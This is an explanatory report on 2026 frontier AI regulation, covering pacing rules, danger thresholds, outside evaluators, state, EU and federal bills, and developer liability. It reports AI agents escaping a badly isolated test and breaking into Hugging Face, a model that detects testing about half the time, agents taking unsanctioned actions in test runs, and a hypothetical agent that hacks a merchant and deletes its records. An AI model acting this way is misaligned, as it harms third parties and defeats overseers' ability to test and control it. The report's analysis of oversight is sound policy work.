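Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work of building more capable successors. Each new model speeds up the research, so the next one arrives sooner. If four successive models took 120, 60, 30 and 15 days to build, the fourth would arrive after 225 days. Stopping all research for 60 days after each of the first three would delay the fourth to day 405 and give people time to study each model before it helped build the next. Amodei compares these pauses to the control rod of a nuclear reactor.

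But research continues during the wait, as staff use the previous model, which may be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours slowing down. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

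Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives similar estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Postponing pretraining for six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly low.

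These figures all come from the same forecasting model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are, so they are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates. A few months is well short of the year or two that Amodei said he wanted. His proposal lets an agency lengthen the wait substantially, and the agency would probably have to do so to reach that goal.

Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean would limit computing power instead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an auditor check the disclosures, and then shift computing power away from research on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping such research at 15% of a company's computing power would gain a year.

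A company could also avoid the waiting period. The rule applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might make many small improvements and argue that none was significant. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that every improvement triggers the wait. The waiting period starts when training ends, and a company could use a nearly finished model before then. Safety work is exempt, but a tool that finds faults in a model's reasoning can also help make the model more capable. Under Anthropic's own rule, the company decides what counts as safety work.

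The rule could also fail even if everyone obeys it. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, and companies would presumably spend much of the 60-day waiting period testing. The rule would keep a model out of the research loop during that time, but the model could still break out of a badly isolated test as early as the first day.

### Halting at a danger threshold

Amodei's fifth principle, called pacing, works more like a conditional halt. Development continues at full speed until a model crosses a threshold, such as being able to help build a biological weapon, and then stops until the developer has adequate safeguards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would let the government limit more directly how fast capabilities grow.

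A conditional halt imposes little burden if the danger never arrives, so people who doubt the danger have less reason to oppose it. But somebody has to recognise when the threshold has been reached, and that can be hard. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez describes how OpenAI's Astra model could detect, about half the time, that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. Testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

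A model with unclear test results can go ahead if regulators have to prove that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove that it is safe. Amodei's September essay leans towards the second rule, because it would require evidence of specific safety properties before a model could go past a checkpoint.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators could judge such evidence, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do. They warn that companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

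### A ban on superintelligence

If nobody can recognise the threshold, staying far away from it may be safer. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little does not help much because the driver can't see the edge. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he argues that Anthropic should stop whether or not its competitors do.

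On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules. Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* that people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Penalties of that size would outweigh the gain from racing even if the chance of being caught was small.

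The bill's definition of superintelligence is a problem because a prosecutor could argue that it already covers today's best models. It includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second definition, covering systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to what the sponsors fear but much harder to test. The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, and Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that its support was unclear.

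An American ban would not bind other countries. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, though few could have afforded a frontier model. Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements. Two published drafts show what such an agreement might contain.

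Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, under which the United States and China would regulate AI jointly. Frontier development would pause for a couple of years and then continue under supervision. Semafor, in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, likened the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Plan S, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is stricter. A coalition led by the same two countries would limit the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence until development could continue safely. Both plans depend on rivals trusting the inspections.

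Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is necessary. He would have the United States pause at once to show China that it is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations fail.

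They disagree most about how hard the safety problem is. Pacing might be enough if careful engineering can solve it in a year or two, but a 60-day wait hardly matters if it needs a decade. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei has not said whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei's answer would show how much of his opposition is about China.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

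Pacing would tend to preserve the current ranking of companies, because a leader that slows down when everyone else does stays in the lead. Amodei presents this as an advantage, writing that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the regulatory-capture argument against pacing and, like Sacks, doubts METR's independence. It reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of METR's funders, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

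A waiting period is hardest on the company with the best new model, but a challenger that reached the frontier would face the same limits just as it was catching up. Conflicts of interest are a good reason for the government to choose the evaluators, whether the rules are strict or lax.

Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the essays. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October. He says it would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now says passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills, and says its response to the next one will show who is right.

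China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and he wants America to keep its lead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* sees a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to move further ahead. It cites a model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses while the weaker side sprints to catch up. In that model, the weaker side stops if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply does not make it stop.

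Many Americans have the opposite worry, that China would overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They learn from American models and published methods, so a slower American frontier would slow them too. ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power to reduce the lead, and delays in releasing models to reduce it little or not at all. The estimates are rough, but they weaken the claim that the United States can do nothing until China agrees. They are less useful for persuading China to sign, because the *Global Times* was complaining about a slowdown that keeps America ahead.

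## The view that outside evaluators should be able to stop a model

Any limit on dangerous models needs somebody to judge whether a model has crossed it. Supporters of outside evaluation want that judge to be independent of the developer. Many also want a bad result to have legal consequences, so that an evaluator who finds a serious danger can trigger an order to withhold the model.

Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman from California, made this case when she and two colleagues outlined a bill in November, saying, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests.

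When a company grades its own model, outsiders learn little from the announcement that it passed, even if the announcement is true, because a careless company would say the same as a careful one. The staff who test the model work for an employer that loses money if they delay it. They can also make honest mistakes, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they advised that a test that was going wrong did not need to stop. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argues that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

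Other hazardous industries do a lot of their own testing. Drug companies run and pay for their own clinical trials, but reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration examine the data, and the drug stays off the market until they approve it. An American nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps its own inspectors on the site. So supporters of outside evaluation need to show only that the developer shouldn't make the final decision, not that outsiders should run every test.

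The comparison slightly overstates how mature AI evaluation is. Drug regulators know roughly how many patients a trial needs, but nobody has an equally settled way to show that an AI model is safe. Nat Purser works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. She says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful. That is a reason to doubt any evaluation that finds no problems, but it does little to justify letting developers evaluate their own models, since they rely on the same immature tests.

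### How an evaluation works

The evaluator first agrees with the developer or a regulator on which model to evaluate, which dangers to look for and how much time to spend. A narrow scope can leave out the most important question. METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, for example, did not cover OpenAI's own investigation.

An evaluator with an ordinary customer account may learn only that the model refuses dangerous requests, not what it could do if someone got past the refusals. Evaluators therefore ask for a version with its safeguards off, the model's written reasoning, and sometimes the weights. To judge the company as well, they need incident logs, details of its monitoring, and staff to interview. A federal draft from June would have given auditors full access to a developer's records, personnel and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress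 With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Evaluators test for each danger differently. For cyberattacks, they give the model a target and see how far it gets. For biological weapons, they can compare how well novices do at laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. For loss of control, they put the model in a situation where cheating or escaping would help it finish its task, and count how often it does.

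Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. In the British AI Security Institute's July tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If each run is independent, an evaluator who did 10 runs would have a 43% chance of seeing none. With 50 runs, the chance falls to about 1%.

A clean result also leaves some risk. If an evaluator sees no bad behaviour in *n* runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So 300 clean runs rule out rates above roughly 1%. A company that then ran the model a million times a day could still see up to 10,000 failures a day. This bound holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for a model that can often tell it is being tested.

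The evaluator then compares the results with a threshold and writes a finding. Often it can report only that it failed to get the model to do something dangerous. The model may be unable to do it, or the evaluator may have needed better tools or more time, so the finding is seldom simply "safe" or "unsafe".

A developer can quietly ignore an evaluator's report that no one else sees. Publishing the report lets customers, courts and legislators act on it, but a full account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, so there is a reasonable case for some redaction.

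Finally, somebody has to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards, wait or stop, and today that is nearly always the developer. Miranda Bogen, who led responsible-AI work at Meta before joining the Center for Democracy & Technology, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that she points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

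### Testing, auditing and licensing

People use the word "evaluation" for three activities. Testing examines what a model can do and what it tends to do. Auditing examines whether a company follows its safety plan, isolates its test computers and responds to its alarms. Licensing is a decision by someone with legal authority that a model may go ahead.

The Hugging Face attack shows why the difference matters. It happened during a test, so more testing before release would not obviously have prevented it. A release licence would not obviously have prevented it either, because one of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI wasn't releasing. An auditor who looked at how OpenAI ran its tests might have noticed the weak isolation, or that staff had seen forbidden internet access in May and carried on. But an auditor who came once a year would have had to visit at the right time to notice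 either.

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan, so a company with an undemanding plan can pass easily. An auditor who instead judges whether the plan is good enough needs a standard, which has to come from a legislature, a regulator or the auditor's own opinion.

### The state laws

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The law covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and counts those with more than $500 million in annual revenue as large. All covered developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

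A large developer must describe the extent to which it uses outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and much less for the largest companies. Brookings observes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do. Codifying it still matters, because a company that ignores its own framework is now breaking the law.

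According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to closely match California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and covers mostly the same large developers as California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a new state office will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators first passed would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment dropped that ban.

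Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires an independent third party to audit a frontier developer's safety practices, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents started breaking into Hugging Face. The audits are annual but do not start until 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's guide for businesses. Tam describes them as compliance audits, so they will be only as demanding as the rules and plans the auditor checks against.

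KPMG (2026) thinks the three laws could together become a de facto national standard. That would be a standard for disclosure. None of the three states requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

A state can still ask a court to stop a model. Eight states suing OpenAI want an injunction against any further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. They also want to bar OpenAI from creating models that can improve themselves until it can ensure that those models will share human values. If a judge granted it, that would be far stricter than anything in the state frontier laws.

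### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act covers more models and allows much larger fines. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act also applies to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU.

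The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, that is €900 million.

The Act does not require an outsider to do the testing, but the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, usually does. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar enough to one already found safe or they look for an evaluator and can't find one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act but must prove its compliance some other way.

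No official approves a model before its release in Europe, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine the developer if it refuses. This comes closer than any of the state laws to what supporters of outside evaluation want, but the power covers only the European market. A developer that withdrew a model from Europe could keep training and using it in California.

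### The bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but by early December 2026 it had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth proposal is Anthropic's draft bill, known as AEGIS, which Politico published in October.

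| Proposal | Who evaluates | What could lead to a halt | Who may halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Rep. Lori Trahan's revision) | Independent verification organisations | "Imminent catastrophic risk", in the July version | The Commerce Secretary, in the July version |
| **MONITOR Act** (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Lack of approval, which every advanced model needs before release | The government, by withholding approval |
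| **SAFE AI Act** (draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet government safety standards, or a serious and immediate danger | The Commerce Secretary |
| **AEGIS** (Anthropic's draft) | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |

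Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. An under secretary of commerce would license the outside evaluators (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Trahan published an outline of her revision on 19 November, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revision sets no binding federal safety standards, so a lot would depend on how strict the evaluators were.

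The MONITOR Act is a true licensing law. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That is a fair description of the approval step, but the administration has kept its rules secret.

The SAFE AI Act would intervene most in companies' internal work. Government staff would test each model before its developer used it internally and again before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. It could use those powers to prevent fully automated AI research.

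The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after it was signed. If the president signed the bill in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. Agencies need time to hire evaluators and write standards, and companies would probably sue over hastily written standards. But the agency could phase the rules in, placing evaluators in the companies and requiring incident reports long before it finished its safety standards.

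The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require rules within 90 days of enactment and let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. It would therefore not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which its sponsors had in mind when they introduced it.

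Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington state, has proposed a framework under which AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress and would have to renew it every 10 years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define an "AI company". This is a large gap because Congress would be deciding which of these companies may exist.

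Any bill that fails to pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

### If the evaluator runs out of time

If an evaluator has 30 days to examine a model and doesn't finish in time, the law can either let the release go ahead or make the company wait. President Trump's June order lets the release go ahead, since it asks developers for no more than 30 days of access beforehand.

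Companies prefer a rule that approves a product automatically unless the agency objects by a deadline. Otherwise an agency that was slow or short of staff could block a product without finding anything wrong with it. An agency that disliked a company could also delay on purpose, and the company would have no decision to appeal.

A rule that lets evaluators block a model's release is only as strong as the agency that enforces it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one plan for federal rules, concludes that the plan's release gate would bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would need the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

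Suppose five developers each submit a new model every 60 days, and an agency has two teams that each need 30 days to examine a model. In 60 days the agency receives five models and can examine four. If models are approved automatically when their review time runs out, one in five is released without a full examination. If approval has to wait for the examination, the queue grows by one model every 60 days and reaches six after a year. Hiring a third team would prevent both problems, because the agency could then examine six models every 60 days.

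The United States has used both rules for new chemicals. Until 2016, a company could start making one if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not acted within 90 days. Congress then changed the law so that the agency has to reach a decision on each new chemical. The EPA has often missed the 90-day deadline since, and manufacturers complain about the delays.

Merger law offers a sensible compromise. Companies planning a large merger normally wait 30 days before going ahead, but the authorities can extend the wait by demanding more information. An AI evaluator could have a similar right to extend the wait before a model's release if it gave written reasons, such as a late handover of the model or a bad result on an early test. Developers would then not benefit from stalling, and the evaluator could not delay a release by failing to respond.

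### How dangerous a model has to be

Under AEGIS, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports.

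Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the threshold came directly from California law. He adds that it doesn't excuse a company from liability below that level, and that it is probably time to revisit thresholds. A high threshold does have advantages. Officials can't use it to punish a company over an offensive chatbot or a minor security flaw, and legislators who fear overregulation are more likely to vote for it.

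But California's SB 53 uses the numbers to define the catastrophic risks that a company must plan for, and a company can plan for a disaster that is years away. AEGIS uses them to decide when the government may act, and also requires the danger to be imminent. By the time officials can prove that more than 50 people are about to be hurt, they may have very little time left to prevent the harm.

The draft's test is also unclear about small chances of large harm. A model with a 1% chance of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people would cause 100 deaths on average, twice the threshold. But the most likely outcome is that nobody dies, and a company's lawyers would argue that a 1% chance is not an imminent risk. A clearer law would set a maximum probability for each level of harm, although evaluators would struggle to estimate such small probabilities.

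Mowshowitz objects that the Hugging Face attack would not have met the threshold, since it killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. He is probably right that it would not have. The draft's threshold is based on risk rather than damage already done, so the Commerce Department could have argued that the same agents might soon do something much worse, but it would have had to convince a judge. The objection is weaker against the draft's reporting rules, because Cimino says a company would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems.

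Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, raised a similar problem with the original FRONTIER Act, which it otherwise welcomed. It wanted the government to be able to make companies fix gaps early, not only when a catastrophe was imminent. That would make the choice of threshold less critical, because an official who could order better isolation of test computers early on would have less need to prove later that a catastrophe was imminent.

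### A judge or an agency

AEGIS would give the final decision to a court. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either. The judge would also have to weigh the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes critics of these terms, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who notes that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

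The June shutdown of its two best models gives Anthropic an obvious reason to want a judge involved. Cimino argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He says a court could act quickly in an emergency, as courts already can when workers are in danger. Even a company that expected to win an appeal might give in to an official who could switch off its main product for a month.

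Mowshowitz would have the government take the model down before arguing about it, with a formal procedure and a quick challenge in court. In his view, judges can reasonably weigh benefits against drawbacks when the danger is a chemical leak, but some AI disasters could be irreversible. He thinks speed matters even more because an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

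Under American safety law, the Labor Department needs a court order to stop dangerous work in a factory but not in a mine. If a factory inspector finds an imminent danger and the employer won't fix it, the department has to ask a federal court for an order, and the court can grant a short one without first hearing the employer. A mine inspector can order everyone out of the dangerous area on the spot, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. Mine accidents can kill many people quickly, so it makes sense that inspectors there don't have to go to court first.

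Frontier AI looks more like the mine, because agents can do a lot of damage in the days a court case might take. OpenAI's agents did their worst damage at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. An immediate order would be less open to abuse if the agency had to work from published criteria, give written reasons and defend the order in court within a few days. The June shutdown had none of these protections.

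AEGIS would also make the Commerce Department and the court the only route to suspending a model, and every other federal agency would lose that power, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Cimino says the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because the government used export controls in June.

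The draft is better than earlier proposals in one respect, because it would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally as well as from releasing it. Mowshowitz calls this a big improvement that companies would have flatly refused before the Hugging Face attack. Amodei's November outline goes further and would also let the government block training. Anthropic hasn't yet published a bill to put the outline into effect.

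### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Under AEGIS, a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. That condition doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the developer also decides whom to hire next time, and an evaluator known for asking difficult questions could lose its customers. AEGIS also sets no standards for evaluators, which could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

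Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. A collapse in house prices was part of the reason, but the inquiry also blamed how the agencies earned their money.

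Experimental evidence also comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year trial, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that had broken the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Random assignment and a central fund would be easy to copy for AI evaluation, but rechecking evaluators' work would be harder because a model's danger is harder to measure than a factory's emissions.

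Supporters of a private market say that competition can also improve quality. Fathom likes that the original FRONTIER Act licenses rival organisations, lets them develop better methods, and allows the government to revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable. Evaluators would therefore risk losing their licences by being lenient. This threat would probably work slowly, though, because the clearest sign of leniency is an accident involving a model that the evaluator passed.

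The government could evaluate models itself, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier companies, this could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry. Civil servants don't depend on developers for future business. But a government evaluator answers to an administration that may be in a dispute with the company, as has happened to Anthropic, and it has to recruit people whom the companies can pay far more.

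Cimino says that Anthropic is still thinking about how to prevent "evaluator shopping" and plans to propose requirements for evaluators. The obvious remedy is for an agency to assign each developer an evaluator from a licensed list and replace that evaluator every few years. Developers would still pay for the evaluations, through fees into a common fund. A developer could object to an evaluator that worked for a competitor. The scheme would be cheap to run because there are so few frontier developers.

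## The view that developers should pay for the harm they cause

An agency that wants to make a model safer has to work out beforehand what might go wrong. Supporters of liability would leave that work to the developer, which knows its own models best, and make it pay for the harm if it misjudges the risks. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that companies feel freer to take risks when other people bear the cost.

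Suppose a company's AI agents do an average of $50 million of damage a year to strangers. One monitoring system would cost $10 million a year and prevent $30 million of the damage. A second would also cost $10 million a year but prevent only another $4 million. If the company never has to pay for the damage, it saves money by buying neither system. Making it pay for all the damage gives it a reason to buy only the first, which is also the cheapest result for society, and regulators don't need to know about either system for this to work.

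The company can use the same calculation to decide whether to release a model at all. If the damage remaining after every worthwhile precaution would cost more than the model earns, the company is better off not releasing it. Weil concludes that full liability would slow AI down only where the risks become comparable to the benefits, which is where he thinks it should slow down.

All of this assumes that the company expects to pay in full. In practice, the victim has to find out who caused the harm, prove it and collect the money. The main route is tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. American judges have developed most of it case by case, so it already applies to frontier AI without a new statute, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). But each state has its own tort law, and few courts have yet ruled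 on general-purpose models.

### One break-in under three rules

A furniture shop tells its AI agent to find the cheapest timber. Without anyone asking it to, the agent breaks into a timber merchant's computers to read the price list, then deletes the merchant's order records. The merchant loses $200,000 and wants the agent's developer to pay, though the two have never dealt with each other.

To win a negligence claim, the merchant must prove four things, listed in *Panel* (Keith, 2026): that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions, that the merchant suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the failure caused the injury. The failure is easier to prove if the developer skipped a test that its competitors run, because courts treat industry practice as evidence of what is reasonable. Causation is harder to prove, because the merchant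 has to show that the skipped test would have prevented this break-in, and nobody may know exactly why the agent broke in.

Liability also depends on the type of loss. Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) that negligence law covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. If the agent had copied the price list and the merchant had lost customers as a result, the merchant might recover nothing. The deleted records are a borderline case, because courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

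Under product liability, the merchant could base its claim on the agent rather than the developer's conduct, but it would have to prove that the agent is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the loss. Courts have usually not treated software as a product unless it is part of a physical object, though that may be changing. To prove that a design is defective, many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative was available, such as an agent that asks before it uses a password, which makes the claim much like negligence. Other states ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is surely true of an agent that commits burglary while shopping for timber.

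Product liability generally covers only things a company sells or distributes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal OpenAI test, so a product claim would fit that case badly.

Strict liability would suit the merchant best, because the developer would be liable no matter how careful it had been. The merchant would have to prove that developing such agents is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and that its loss came from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI this way. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks they are unlikely to if they see AI as socially useful. Courts also usually decline to apply the rule to the maker of a dangerous product after it has been sold. The influential guidance that American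 judges use excludes activities in common use, and AI is becoming more common every month.

Under all three rules, the developer might argue that the agent acted on its own. California has barred that defence since January 2026. According to Srinivasan's *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (2026), the law is less clear when one company's agent hands work to another company's agent and the combination causes harm. The developer might also point to its contract with the shop. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The merchant never signed the developer's contract with the shop, so it can still sue the developer, but the developer may then try to make the shop pay.

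### Whether negligence can cover the decision to release

Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts ask questions that are too narrow. If he hits someone with his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to treat AI the same way and check whether the developer ran the standard tests, without asking whether anyone should have released a model that nobody understands. A developer could then run all the standard tests, cause a disaster and owe nothing, if those tests aren't good enough.

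Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about the law. In 2014 Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, even if it makes and labels the drug carefully. If a developer told a jury that its model's crime had been impossible to predict or prevent, it would invite the question of why it released the model. Ramakrishnan looked for AI cases in which a developer had tried this defence and found none. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

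He is probably right that a jury would have little sympathy for the developer of the timber-buying agent. Weil's worry is stronger where a developer has followed its industry's usual practices, because a jury would then need a reason to think the whole industry is careless.

Ramakrishnan also proposes a way to help the merchant without strict liability. If a model does something that would plainly be a crime if a person did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The developer could still try to show that it had been careful. Courts already reason this way about some accidents that rarely happen unless somebody was careless. For break-ins, the proposal would remove much of the practical difference between the two rules.

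### Harm larger than the company

Under any liability rule, a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $100 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society and $50 million to the developer, so the threat of a lawsuit would lead it to spend about a tenth of what it should.

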